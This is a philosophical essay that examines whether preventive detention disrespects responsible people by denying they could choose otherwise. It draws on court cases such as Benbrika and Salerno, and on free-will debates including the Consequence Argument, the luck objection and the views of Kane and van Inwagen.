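# Free will, determinism and the objection that preventive restraint denies a person could choose otherwise

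## Preventive restraint and the question of free will

Preventive restraint means limiting a person's liberty because of what others expect that person to do, not as punishment for something the person did. It ranges from curfews and orders to stay away from a place to detention. Many of the usual objections are practical, such as that predictions of violence are often wrong and that confinement is costly and hard to end. The objection examined here is that the state disrespects responsible people when it confines them for what it expects them to do, because it treats them as unable to choose otherwise. This objection, called the disrespect charge here, would remain even if the predictions were good. It raises the old philosophical problem of whether anyone is ever able to choose otherwise, and in what sense.

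### Punishment, prevention and commitment

Abdul Nacer Benbrika has been subject to both punishment and preventive restraint. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Victoria convicted him of belonging to a terrorist organisation and directing its activities, and his punishment was an effective term of 15 years. The term expired on 5 November 2020. On 24 December a court ordered a further three years' detention because of the risk he posed, although he had committed no new crime.

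In *Minister for Home Affairs v Benbrika* (2021), Benbrika argued that, exceptional cases aside, the state may hold a citizen in custody only as part of judging and punishing guilt. A majority of the High Court of Australia rejected the argument. The majority relied on the law's safeguards, which require a judge to find that the risk of certain offences is "unacceptable" and that no less restrictive measure would be effective. It compared the scheme to other accepted exceptions that protect the community, such as detaining people with a mental illness or an infectious disease.

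The comparison with mental illness is awkward because the state confines mentally ill people on a ground that did not apply to Benbrika. A standard American example is *Addington v. Texas* (1979), which concerned a man committed to a mental hospital by Texas. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987) cites it as authority for detaining mentally unstable people who present a danger to the public. Such commitment is preventive, but it rests on both danger and a disorder that may leave the person unable to govern their own conduct. Preventive detention does not rest on such a disorder. *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019) points out that it normally falls on people who are more or less fully autonomous, and the disrespect charge concerns only these people.

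A single prison term can be part punishment and part prevention. In the same chapter's example, an offender is sentenced to ten years, but desert, general deterrence and all other non-preventive purposes could justify only five. If the authorities keep him past the fifth year because a risk assessment came out badly, the rest of his term is preventive detention, even though the court imposed it as part of a sentence.

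Courts have had to distinguish preventive detention from punishment. Anthony Salerno, whom prosecutors described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, was arrested in 1986, and a judge ordered him held until trial, finding that no conditions of release would keep the community safe. Salerno argued that this was punishment before trial. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and classed the detention as "regulatory, not penal". It considered first what Congress had intended, and then whether the detention had some purpose other than punishment and was not excessive for that purpose. Under this test, detention could count as punishment for one person and not for another, even if they were held in similar cells for similar periods. The Court left open how long such detention could last before it became punitive.

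In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy* (2011), Stephen Morse, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the traditional limits on detention "desert/disease jurisprudence". Under these limits, the state may in principle detain only people who deserve it for a crime or people whose disorder means they are not responsible. According to Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State*, the legal scholar Michael Corrado holds that punishment and the threat of it are the only permissible ways to use force against crime by responsible people, however dangerous they are. In practice, the law has always allowed exceptions. The *Salerno* opinion lists several, including enemy aliens detained in wartime and a man whom a governor jailed without probable cause during an insurrection. Morse concedes that keeping to the limits makes the public less safe, but still thinks they are the best guarantee of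 liberty and autonomy.

The traditional limits on preventive restraint rest on the presumption of harmlessness, the principle that the state should treat responsible people as if they will not do serious harm, unless their own conduct has given it grounds to do otherwise. This principle applies to future conduct, much as the presumption of innocence applies to past conduct.

### Determinism and the three main views of free will

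In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) adopts a common definition of free will as the capacity of a rational agent to choose a course of action from several alternatives. List observes that judges use something like this idea every day. They attribute a premeditated crime to the free will of the person who committed it, but not harm that someone causes while sleepwalking. They can make this distinction without settling a question of physics.

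The philosophical problem begins with determinism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2003) defines roughly as the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. More exactly, if determinism is true, a complete description of the world at some moment long ago and a complete statement of the laws of nature logically entail every truth about what happens later, including what each person will decide tomorrow. Only one future is consistent with that past and those laws, although a different past could have led to a different future.

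If each decision was settled in this way before the person was born, could the person have decided differently? Philosophers' answers fall into three main groups.

Libertarianism is the view that people have free will and that free will requires some choices to be undetermined. (It is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name.) A libertarian must therefore reject determinism. Compatibilism is the view that free will, or moral responsibility, is possible even if determinism is true. Compatibilists disagree about whether free will requires the ability to do otherwise. Some, including List, think that it does and that a determined agent can have this ability in the relevant sense. Others think that an agent can act freely without it.

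Free will scepticism is the view that no one has the free will needed to deserve blame or punishment. A sceptic can hold this view without taking a position on whether determinism is true. Shaw explains in *Justice without Moral Responsibility* that some sceptics argue that if factors such as genes and upbringing determine our actions, we are not responsible for our actions, because we are not responsible for those factors. Many sceptics add that we would not be responsible for undetermined actions either, because which action occurred would be a matter of luck. Libertarians usually accept something like the first argument and must answer the second, while compatibilists reject the first.

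The best figures on how philosophers divide come from a survey run by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, in October and November 2020. Bourget and Chalmers report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers they invited completed it. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will, while 11.4% gave some other answer. (The total slightly exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one view.) The survey's results page, PhilPapers' *Free will*, lists only 4.55% as agnostic or undecided.

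Opinion had moved little since an earlier survey in 2009. In comparable departments, counted slightly differently, compatibilism rose from 59.1% to 62.8%, while libertarianism and the denial of free will each fell by a point or two. Fewer than a quarter of those invited completed the survey, and Bourget and Chalmers discuss the selection bias that may result. The sample was also drawn from philosophers who work or publish in English. The number of philosophers who hold a view is weak evidence of its truth, but it does matter for the disrespect charge. If the charge works only on libertarian assumptions, it rests on a premise that fewer than one in five of these philosophers accept.

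### Determined, predictable and known in advance

People arguing about preventive restraint often move from "we can predict what he will do" to "he cannot do anything else", partly because three different properties of an act are easy to confuse: that it is determined, that it is predictable, and that someone knows of it in advance.

Whether an act is determined depends on the past and the laws of nature, while whether it is predictable also depends on what the predictors can find out and calculate. A double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, obeys deterministic equations in classical mechanics, but nobody can forecast its path for long because the smallest error in measuring its starting position soon grows large. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay, yet physicists can predict very accurately what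 fraction of a large sample will have decayed in an hour. Human conduct could be like either, or a mixture of the two. How well someone's behaviour can be forecast therefore does not show whether it is determined or free. List accordingly denies that free will requires unpredictability.

Determinism also differs from fatalism, the thesis that events are destined to happen no matter what anyone does, and a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry warns against confusing the two. Under determinism, what people do is often what brings an event about, and if they had acted differently the event might not have occurred. A state that confines people to prevent crimes cannot consistently be fatalist about those crimes, since it would then expect the confinement to fail.

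Knowledge in advance raises a subtler problem. Suppose a friend knows that Ana will answer the telephone at nine tomorrow. Nobody can know something false, so it follows that Ana will answer. It does not follow that she must. Compare two statements:

- Necessarily, if the friend knows that Ana will answer, then Ana will answer.
- If the friend knows that Ana will answer, then Ana will necessarily answer.

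The first claim is true because of what the word "know" means, but it doesn't support the second, which is much stronger. If Ana had been going to let the telephone ring, the friend would have been mistaken, and so would not have known what she would do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* traces the whole supposed conflict between foreknowledge and free will to this kind of modal fallacy (an error in reasoning about what is possible or necessary), and claims that the problem disappears once the error is corrected.

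That is probably too quick for one special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* sets out an older argument about a God who cannot be wrong. If God believed yesterday that Ana would answer, nobody can now change the fact that he believed it. Because his belief cannot be false, it guarantees that she will answer, so it seems that nobody, including Ana, can now change that either. This argument does not obviously rest on the slip. It relies on the ideas that the past is beyond our control and that whatever the past guarantees is also beyond our control, and philosophers still dispute both. The dispute matters less to assessors, judges and police than it might seem, because it arises only for infallible belief. Ordinary foreknowledge, the kind a friend or a parole board might have, does not make anything necessary.

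### Mara

A single recurring example helps keep these points apart. Mara is an adult of sound mind who has committed no offence and faces no charge. She differs from Benbrika, who had a conviction, from Salerno, who was awaiting trial, and from a patient committed because of a mental disorder. Her story has two versions.

In version A, assessors give Mara a 70% chance of committing a serious assault within a year. Suppose the figure is accurate, meaning that about seventy of every hundred people with her score would commit such an assault if left free. The assessors cannot tell whether Mara is one of them. In version B, she is certain to commit a serious assault unless someone stops her. In both versions, the state confines her and she commits no serious assault.

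Version A is more realistic, but it is open to an obvious objection unrelated to free will, which is that Mara may be one of the thirty. Version B removes that objection because it has no risk of error. If confining her is still wrong in Version B, the reason must be something other than bad prediction, and disrespect is a leading candidate.

It is easy to read too much into version B, however, because it does not include the reason why the assault is certain. Perhaps determinism is true and the assessors have worked out its consequences, or perhaps Mara has made up her mind and always carries out what she decides. The certainty is also conditional. The assessors know that Mara would commit an assault if they left her alone, but they cannot know that she will, because she never does. They have a probability in version A and a certainty about what she would do in version B, so neither version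 includes the claim that she is unable to refrain. An official who moved from either to a claim about what she *can* do would need a further premise from outside the forecast.

Perhaps the state still relies on such a premise without stating it. It can warn people it expects to offend, threaten them with punishment, and wait to see what they do, but it confined Mara without waiting. By confining her, does the state deny that she could choose otherwise?

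## What the disrespect charge says

David Cole, an American constitutional lawyer, gave one version of the disrespect charge in 2009. He wrote that to lock someone up on the prediction that he will do something dangerous and illegal if left free is "in an important sense, to deny his autonomy". Cole still accepted preventive detention, within careful limits, where prosecution is not a realistic option, as with enemy soldiers in a war.

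In *Pre-Trial Detention and the Presumption of Innocence*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff (2013) objects that jailing defendants before trial fails to treat them as responsible agents. "Responsible agents ought to be left free to determine their own conduct," he writes, and the state may properly coerce them only once they "embark on a criminal enterprise".

More bluntly, Stephen Morse in 1999 called pure preventive detention an "anathema", because a state that values liberty and autonomy has "no moral or political warrant" to lock up responsible people who have done nothing wrong. He exempted quarantine, arguing that its justification does not depend on anything the infected person might do. In his 2011 article, Morse added that pure preventive detention treats the agent "as a wild beast who is not governed by reason".

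People facing detention have made the charge too. FindLaw's *The Upcoming Supreme Court Sexual Predator Case* reports that a man named Crane, whom Kansas wanted to confine under its sexual predator law, argued that putting him behind bars to prevent possible future harm would deny his dignity and autonomy.

These statements object to the same practice, but not all for the same reason. Duff and Morse (in 1999) say what the state may not do to responsible people, while Morse's remark about the wild beast concerns how the state regards them. The legal scholar Denise Meyerson combines both complaints in a 2009 passage that *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* identifies as the most complete version of the argument. She argues that the state assumes people will do harm even though they can choose not to, "thereby denying them the opportunity to choose differently".

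Corrado (1996), in *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey*, shares the intuition behind the disrespect charge, which he describes as the idea that someone still capable of choosing and acting freely has not yet forfeited the right to do so. But he warns that it is hard to give this idea any meaning "without falling into the worst sort of platitude". He also denies that human freedom self-evidently rules out preventive detention, since many people who have thought seriously about the matter do not see that it does. If he is right, anyone who makes the charge has to argue that freedom rules out detention, not assume it.

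### The argument in steps

Applied to Mara, the sane adult whom the state confines although she has committed no offence, the argument might run as follows:

1. Mara is a responsible person.
2. Responsible people can refrain from committing crimes.
3. By confining Mara for what it expects her to do, the state treats her as someone who cannot refrain.
4. The state therefore misrepresents her, and wrongs her by doing so.

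The first premise is true by stipulation. The second raises the question of free will. If nobody can do anything other than what they actually do, then responsible people who commit crimes could not have refrained, and a state that treated Mara as unable to refrain might be describing her correctly. In that case it would not wrong her by misrepresenting her, though it could still wrong her in some other way.

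Step 4 also makes a moral claim that the earlier steps do not establish. A doctor who thinks a patient is frailer than she is has made a mistake but has not necessarily insulted her. Most people would probably agree that it is worse to treat a responsible adult as incapable of obeying the law, especially when the adult is locked up as a result, but someone who makes the disrespect charge has to explain why.

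Finally, "can" must mean the same thing in premise 2 ("can refrain") and premise 3 ("cannot refrain"). If premise 2 is about Mara's psychological abilities and premise 3 is about her lack of opportunity once she is in a cell, both may be true and the state has not misrepresented anything.

### "Will not" and "cannot"

Premise 3 is the weakest as it stands, because the assessors' forecast does not include the claim that Mara is unable to refrain. Inferring that inability from what they know would repeat the mistake in the case of Ana and the telephone.

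Suppose the state leaves Mara free in version B. Let K stand for "the assessors know that Mara will attack", A for "Mara will attack", and □ for "necessarily". The assessors' knowledge supports □(K → A), but the claim that she cannot refrain would require K → □A, in which the attack itself is necessary.

The mistake is easier to make about Mara than about Ana because Mara is locked up because of what the assessors know, and she then cannot attack anyone. But she cannot attack because the door is locked, and the forecast never took away her ability to refrain from attacking.

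People often predict each other's choices confidently without implying that the other person could not choose otherwise. A shopkeeper who has employed the same cashier for twenty years may be sure that she will not rob the till tonight, but he does not think she is incapable of it. It would be odd for her to take offence at his confidence, so predicting someone's free choices is not insulting in itself.

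Version A gives even less support to premise 3. The assessors put Mara in a group of a hundred people, about thirty of whom would commit no serious assault if left free. Those thirty would refrain, so they can refrain, and it follows that a score like Mara's does not mark out people who are unable to. (It does not follow that the other seventy could also have refrained. The score leaves that question open.)

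In real cases the state may not even claim that the person will offend. Corrado discusses Foucha, a Louisiana man found not guilty of burglary and a firearms offence by reason of insanity. Drugs had so affected his mind that he did not know what he was doing. He later recovered, and two doctors agreed that he was sane, but the trial court refused to release him because the doctors would not certify that he was no longer dangerous. Part of the worry was that he might take drugs again. Louisiana's statute required Foucha to prove that he was safe, so the state could hold him without claiming that he would do anything. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the statute down in 1992.

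In other cases a state has claimed that a person literally cannot control his behaviour. Kansas confined Leroy Hendricks, who had abused children, after his prison sentence ended, under the same law it later used against Crane. The Supreme Court upheld the confinement in 1997. Law & Liberty takes the ruling to mean that a state may detain a person indefinitely if it judges him incapable of controlling his behaviour. Hendricks had more or less agreed with that judgment, saying that the only sure way he could keep from abusing children again was to die. In Crane's case in 2002, the Court required proof of "serious difficulty" in controlling behaviour, which falls well short of total inability.

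Premise 3 is at least close to the truth for people confined under such laws, and the dispute is then about whether the state has its facts right. The premise needs other support for people like Salerno, whom a court held only because he was dangerous. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, two scholars of criminal justice, allow for both situations in their 2014 book on preventive justice. They say that a judgment of serious risk rests either on the claim that the person lacks the capacity to choose to do right or on the claim that he has it and will not use it.

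### What the state expresses by confining her

A defender of premise 3 could reply that officials' beliefs about Mara are irrelevant. The officials lock her up, as they would a patient who had no control over her actions, and in that sense they treat her as if she had none.

*Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* tests this idea on the barriers that divide highways to prevent head-on collisions. A barrier stops a careless driver exactly as it would stop a stray animal, yet no driver has cause to feel insulted. If barriers are respectful because the state also reasons with drivers, for example by urging them to take breaks when they are tired, then the state could make detention respectful by adding measures that engage the detainee's reason, such as talking therapy, and it often does. So the disrespect charge either applies to highway barriers too or doesn't apply to detention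 that includes such measures. It does count against a state that locks Mara up without trying to reason with her, but that is a complaint about how the state detains her, and better therapy might answer it.

The chapter then asks which judgment about detainees might lie behind their detention. Its example is Arama, who receives a short period of detention and a longer course of therapy. Officials who believed that she could not respond to reasons would hardly bother with the therapy. More plausibly, they think she can respond to moral reasons but sometimes fails to, and so is less responsive to them than most people. (They need not think even this. They might believe that she is morally ordinary and lives in circumstances that would tempt anyone.)

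Suppose that very rich people are more inclined than others to evade tax, and that the state, knowing this, concentrates its enforcement on them. The officials are acting on a prediction of moral failure, but the chapter doubts that they disrespect anyone. It finds no principle that would condemn all preventive detention without also condemning the tax officials. It rejects the proposal that the prediction is disrespectful only when the state goes on to impose something severe, because if disrespect lies in the judgment behind an act, the severity of the act should make no difference to it.

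That seems right about severity, but the cases also differ in whether the person gets to decide. A rich taxpayer under scrutiny still has to decide whether to file an honest return, even if officials have closed off some ways of cheating. Mara does not get to decide whether to obey the law on assault, because the state has acted before she could. Perhaps the insult lies more in losing that decision than in the officials' opinion of her.

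Duff offers a different account of the insult in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?* (2013). He imagines approaching a stranger to ask for directions. If the stranger backs away or produces a weapon, Duff will feel insulted, even though the stranger has no way of knowing that Duff is trustworthy, because the stranger has assumed "without any basis in my conduct" that he is not. Duff thinks that citizens owe each other a modest trust of this kind until a person's own conduct shows it to be unwarranted. This includes trusting that others will not commit crimes, as well as that they have not already done so.

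On this account, the state can insult Mara while fully accepting that she is able to refrain, because it doesn't trust that she will. Duff's view does not condemn every precaution. Locks and burglar alarms normally hinder only people who are already trying to break in, and airport security checks, if they are not too burdensome, are acceptable because they apply to everyone who flies. But confinement burdens Mara in particular, before she has begun anything.

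The disrespect charge is harder to defend in version B, where the state's distrust of Mara is accurate. Duff can reply that accuracy is not enough, because a citizen loses this trust through her own conduct and Mara has done nothing. An opponent will ask why only past conduct should count as evidence when better evidence is available. Duff cannot answer that the state has misjudged Mara, because in version B it has not.

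By confining Mara, the state may also be expressing only that it will not let other people bear the risk, and nothing about her abilities or character. Officials who quarantine a traveller do roughly the same. But unlike an infectious traveller, who can be dangerous whatever she decides, Mara is dangerous only because of a decision she is expected to make, so a state that confines her has to take some view of how she will choose.

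### Three readings of "could choose otherwise"

Much of the difficulty comes from the phrase "could choose otherwise", which can refer to the openness of Mara's future, to a capacity she has, or to an entitlement.

On the first reading, Mara could choose otherwise if her choice is undetermined, meaning that the laws of nature and the past up to her decision leave it possible for her to attack or refrain. This requires determinism to be false of her decision itself, since an undetermined event in a distant star would give her no further options. The assessors' 70% figure doesn't show whether her decision is undetermined, because it could reflect real chance in the decision or just their ignorance of its causes. Version B fits this reading badly. If both outcomes remain possible until Mara decides, it is hard to see how anyone could be certain in advance, unless she had already settled the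 matter, say by a resolution she freely made last month and will not revisit.

If Mara's decisions were undetermined before she was confined, they still are. She may still resolve to attack someone, or resolve not to, though confinement keeps her from carrying out an attack. Officials may also confine her so early that she never faces the decision, and so never has what the philosopher Saul Smilansky calls a "window of moral opportunity". Whether officials *deny* that her future is open is a separate question. Few of them can have a view about it, and they don't need one to confine her.

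The phrase "could choose otherwise" can also describe a capacity. Mara can understand that assault is wrong, and she can hold back for that reason or because she would go to prison. Facts about Mara would make this true, and we can look for them in ordinary ways, such as finding out whether she has kept her temper when provoked, or whether she would hit someone with a police officer beside her. People can have a capacity without using it, as a French speaker does when she is silent. So Mara may be able to refrain even in version B, where she is certain not to. Philosophers dispute whether she would still have this capacity, in a sense that matters, if determinism were true.

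Locking Mara up leaves the capacity in place, at least at first, but takes away the opportunity to use it, much as draining a pool leaves swimmers able to swim but with nowhere to do it. This fits Meyerson's complaint about a lost opportunity, but not the complaint that the state treats Mara as incapable, since draining a pool doesn't imply that the swimmers can't swim. Anyone who makes the charge on this reading has to find the denial elsewhere, most obviously in the reason the state gives, as when Kansas said that Hendricks could not control himself.

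Or the phrase may mean that the choice is Mara's to make. A moral or political principle about who gets to decide would make this true, although the principle might apply only to people who have the capacity to choose. Duff and Corrado seem to have something like this in mind when Duff writes that responsible agents "ought" to be left free and Corrado speaks of a right that the person has not forfeited. Cole's phrase could have either meaning, because "autonomy" can mean the power to govern oneself or the right to do so.

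Confinement directly overrides an entitlement of this kind, even if officials hold no false belief about Mara. Suppose an official knows for certain how she will vote and, to save her the trip, fills in her ballot paper exactly as she would have. He agrees that she could have voted for someone else. He still wrongs her, because she was entitled to cast the vote herself.

The analogy is imperfect, since Mara may vote for whichever candidate she likes but has no right to commit an assault. If she has an entitlement here, it must be to decide for herself whether to obey the law and to be held responsible for what she does. On Duff's view, this entitlement would end when she embarks on the crime, and the police may then stop her. In version B, a state that respects it must let Mara go free even though it knows she will seriously hurt somebody unless someone intervenes at the last moment.

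## Whether the charge needs an undetermined choice

According to one version of the disrespect charge, confinement closes a future that was open to Mara. Libertarians think a future can be open to her in this sense only if her decision is undetermined. Their best-known argument is the Consequence Argument, which the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen developed in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Roughly, if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the distant past and the laws of nature. We have no choice about the past or the laws, so we have no choice about what follows from them, including our own acts.

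### The Consequence Argument line by line

Suppose that the state leaves Mara free in version B, that she commits the assault, and that determinism is true. Let P stand for "Mara commits the assault", P₀ for a complete description of the world at some time before anyone had a choice about anything, and L for the laws of nature. As before, □ means "necessarily". The argument adds an operator, N, where Np means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. It also needs two rules:

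- Alpha: from □p, deduce Np. Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, such as the fact that 317 is a prime number.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), deduce Nq. If nobody has a choice about p, or about the fact that q is true if p is, then nobody has a choice about q.

Van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, illustrates a rule like beta with dinosaurs. Nobody can do anything about the fact that the last dinosaur died long before van Inwagen was born, or about the fact that, if it did, he has never seen a living one. So nobody can do anything about the fact that he has never seen a living dinosaur.

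The standard version has seven lines, which *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* sets out:

1. □((P₀ & L) → P). This follows from determinism.
2. □(P₀ → (L → P)). This is line 1 rearranged.
3. N(P₀ → (L → P)). From line 2, by alpha.
4. NP₀. A premise: nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → P). From lines 3 and 4, by beta.
6. NL. A premise: nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
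7. NP. From lines 5 and 6, by beta.

Line 7 means that nobody, including Mara, ever had a choice about whether she would commit the assault. The argument doesn't depend on the act being an assault, so if it works, it works for every act anyone has ever performed. A compatibilist who thinks Mara could have refrained must reject one of the rules or premises. David Lewis, for example, rejected the premise about the laws on one interpretation of it.

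Thomas McKay and David Johnson challenged the rules in 1996 by showing that alpha and beta together have the unwelcome result that if nobody has a choice about either of two facts, nobody has a choice about the two together. It is a truth of logic that if p is true, then if q is true, both are, so alpha gives N(p → (q → (p & q))). If nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about q, two uses of beta then give N(p & q).

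A counterexample shows that this is wrong. Suppose Mara has a fair coin in her pocket and never tosses it. She had no choice about its not landing heads, because she could not have made it land heads. For the same reason, she had no choice about its not landing tails. But she did have a choice about its landing neither way, since she could have tossed it. Alpha is hard to doubt, so beta seems to be the faulty principle. Uzquiano notes in *The Consequence Argument* that van Inwagen acknowledged the problem in 2000.

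One repair is to strengthen N. In his 2009 chapter, van Inwagen calls a fact "untouchable" if nobody could ever have done anything about it, whatever they knew and however lucky they were. With luck, Mara could have tossed the coin and got heads, so the fact that it didn't land heads is not untouchable, and the counterexample fails. No amount of luck would have let her change the distant past or the laws of nature.

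The other repair, proposed by David Widerker and later by Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield, replaces the rule with "beta-2", under which we may deduce Nq from Np only if p necessitates q. The argument then needs just two steps. Nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together, and these necessitate the assault, so nobody has a choice about the assault. The coin example doesn't refute this rule, but according to *Choices, conditionals, and necessity* (2020), similar counterexamples do.

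Even the original counterexample is open to dispute. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that it works only on a certain interpretation of "no choice about", and only if we deny that there must be a fact about whether the untossed coin would have landed heads or tails. If there is such a fact, Mara could have made the coin land that way by tossing it, so she did have a choice about one of the two original facts.

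The coin case gives a compatibilist little help with Mara. It relies on the difference between affecting a result and ensuring it, and Mara apparently can't affect the distant past or the laws of nature at all. A compatibilist would do better to challenge the premises about the past and the laws.

### What follows for Mara if determinism is true

If the argument is sound and determinism is true, Mara could never have refrained in version B, and confining her takes away no alternative she had. The same goes for version A. Among a hundred people with her score, the past and the laws of nature would lead about seventy to commit a serious assault and about thirty to refrain, and none of them could have done anything else. The 70% figure would reflect only the assessors' ignorance of which people would commit an assault.

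Mara would still lose her home, her work and her friends' company. She may object to her confinement for those reasons, but not because it took away an undetermined choice.

If determinism rules out alternatives for Mara, it also rules them out for the officials who confined her. Van Inwagen points out that telling someone "you shouldn't have done that" implies that the person could have done something else. If the officials could not have left Mara free, it would be a mistake to tell them that they should have. So a libertarian who came to believe in determinism would lose both the premise about Mara and the grounds for criticizing anyone for confining her.

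This version of the charge therefore depends on physics. Quantum events may be undetermined, but van Inwagen notes that many philosophers and scientists think a human organism is deterministic for all practical purposes, much as a digital computer seems to be. Whether Mara had an alternative would depend on whether tiny undetermined events ever affect a decision. No court hearing a case like Benbrika's could find that out, and it would be strange if his complaint could not be judged until someone did. This makes the charge much less secure than the people who bring it seem to think. It does not refute the charge, since what we owe to others often depends on facts that are hard to establish, such as whether an animal feels pain.

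Even if determinism is true, confinement takes away some of Mara's ability to deliberate. Van Inwagen describes someone who is wondering whether to leave a room when they hear a click that may have been the door locking. He thinks they can no longer try to decide whether to leave, only whether to get up and try the door. Mara knows that her door is locked, so she can't try to decide whether to obey the law on assault tonight. If she weren't confined, she could, even if only one outcome was ever possible. The ability to deliberate may well be worth protecting, but someone who defends the charge on this ground is no longer relying on an undetermined choice.

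### A thousand replays

If instead determinism is false and the 70% in version A is a real chance in Mara's own decision, both futures are open. A thought experiment by van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, casts doubt on whether this helps the libertarian. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes the version from his 2000 paper "Free Will Remains a Mystery", in which Alice must choose between lying and telling the truth. God repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before she chooses and lets events run on. After 1,001 replays, she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. Van Inwagen suggests that anyone watching would become convinced that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance.

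If we could replay Mara's undetermined decision 1,000 times with exactly the same past and the same laws, she might commit the assault in 700 replays and refrain in 300. If her decision were determined, all 1,000 replays would come out the same. Because she refrains in some of the undetermined replays, she could refrain given that same past and those same laws. According to the Consequence Argument, she would lack this alternative under determinism.

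It is less clear that the replays show Mara has control. Up to the moment of decision, she has the same character and reasons in the 300 replays as in the 700, and she has tried just as hard to keep her temper. Nothing about her explains why she refrains in one replay and attacks in the next, so the difference looks like luck. Philosophers call this the luck objection to libertarianism.

Van Inwagen argues the point with a story about Jane, who is deciding whether to confess a lie. A pulse of current in her brain is approaching a fork. If it goes left she will confess, if it goes right she will stay silent, and nothing determines which way it will go. The direction does not seem to be up to Jane, because if she did something that made the pulse go left, its going left would not be undetermined, and if she did nothing of the kind, it went left without her making it do so.

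Without using words such as "luck" or "chance", *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* asks libertarians to explain how an exercise of free will differs from an openly randomised outcome. A second Mara might have a device in her brain that randomly picks "attack" seven times in ten and "refrain" the other three. A thousand replays of her life would look much the same as a thousand replays of the first Mara's. Confining the second Mara would deprive her of a random draw, which hardly seems like an insult to her powers of choice. A libertarian has to explain what else the first Mara would lose by being confined.

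The proportions themselves prove little, though. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, distinguishes three possible results, and a proportion that settles between 0 and 1 is only one of them. If Mara had refrained in all 1,000 replays, we would suspect that something had determined her decision. If the proportion had never settled, she would have seemed erratic. It is hard to think of any result that would show control, so the replays are a poor test of it. The luck objection is better put without them, as the claim that nothing about Mara before she decides accounts for which way she decides.

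### Kane and the agent-causal reply

The philosopher Robert Kane, one of the best-known defenders of libertarianism, replies that Mara can be responsible for either outcome because she is trying to bring about both. *The Significance of Free Will* (1996) sets out his theory of choices in which people feel torn. Mara wants to hit the man who has humiliated her, but she also wants to be someone who doesn't do that. On Kane's view, she is making two efforts of will at once, and the conflict between them makes it undetermined which will succeed. Whichever succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Kane compares a man who tries to smash a glass table when it is undetermined whether his blow will break it. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that it might not have.

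This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an undetermined act can't be the agent's own. In the 300 replays, Mara succeeds in holding back and deserves some credit for that. But unlike the man with the table, who was trying to do only one thing, Mara is trying to do two incompatible things, and Kane has not explained how it is up to her which effort succeeds.

In *Free Will and Preactions*, Wisniewski (2009) quotes Kane's definition of "ultimate control", which agents have when it is up to them which of several choices will occur, and not up to anything outside their control. In Wisniewski's own example, someone who likes apples and pears equally stands before an apple tree and a pear tree. Nothing determines which fruit she will pick, but he denies that her choice is random, because a truly random event might have made her recite a poem or turn a somersault. His argument shows only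 that her reasons limit the options. A coin toss is also limited to heads or tails, and we still call the result random.

Other libertarians appeal to agent causation. Normally one event causes another, as when a spark causes a fire. On the agent-causal view, people can also cause things themselves, in a way that no event inside them fully accounts for. It was up to Jane whether to confess because she caused her decision and was able to cause the opposite decision instead.

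Van Inwagen describes two standard objections to agent causation. The first is that it is unclear what we add to "Jane decided to speak" by saying that she agent-caused the decision. Defenders reply that causation between events is just as hard to explain. The second is that Jane's becoming the cause of her decision is itself an undetermined event, so we can ask whether that event was up to her. Defenders say it was, because she caused that as well, and caused her causing it, and so on forever. Van Inwagen does not claim this is false, but says he does not understand agent causation and that it explains "a mystery by a mystery". In a passage that the online article *Peter van Inwagen* quotes, he includes agent causation in the replays. The agent causes the crucial brain event in some replays and not in others, and he concludes that adding agent causation doesn't remove the problem.

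An agent-causalist could answer that the replays show only what Mara does, not who or what caused it, and that the cause is the only difference that matters between her and the Mara with the device. That seems fair, but it leaves the objector with nothing to check. Van Inwagen still believes in free will, partly because, when he faces an important decision, he can't seriously believe that what he does isn't up to him.

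If either reply succeeds, confining Mara in version A takes away an alternative that was hers to choose. If neither does, her future is open under indeterminism but she doesn't control it, and the charge is no stronger than it was under determinism.

Version B raises a different problem, because Kane thinks a person can act freely and responsibly even when her settled character determines what she does. For this, some earlier choices, which he calls "self-forming actions", must have been undetermined and helped to form that character. Kane's usual example is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have told his accusers that he could do no other. Perhaps Mara spent years choosing to nurse a grudge, and her character now makes the assault certain unless someone stops her.

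Kane could hold this Mara fully responsible for the assault if she committed it. But he could not say that confinement takes away her chance to refrain, because she has already closed it off herself. To argue that confinement takes away an open alternative, a libertarian who follows him would have to find a self-forming choice still ahead of her that might change her before she attacked anyone. If there were one, the assault would not be certain. On Kane's view, then, this argument gets weaker as the forecast gets more certain.

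### Knowing an undetermined act in advance

Amit Pundik, a legal scholar at Tel Aviv University, denies the assumption made so far that assessors can estimate the probability of a free choice. His *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* starts from the reluctance of criminal courts to convict people on evidence such as the crime rate where they live. He suggests that courts implicitly assume that a culpable act must be free, and that free acts have no probability at all, not merely one that is hard to discover. On this view, if a man called Broyer stands outside a bank, freely deciding whether to rob it, any estimate of what he will do is as bad as any other.

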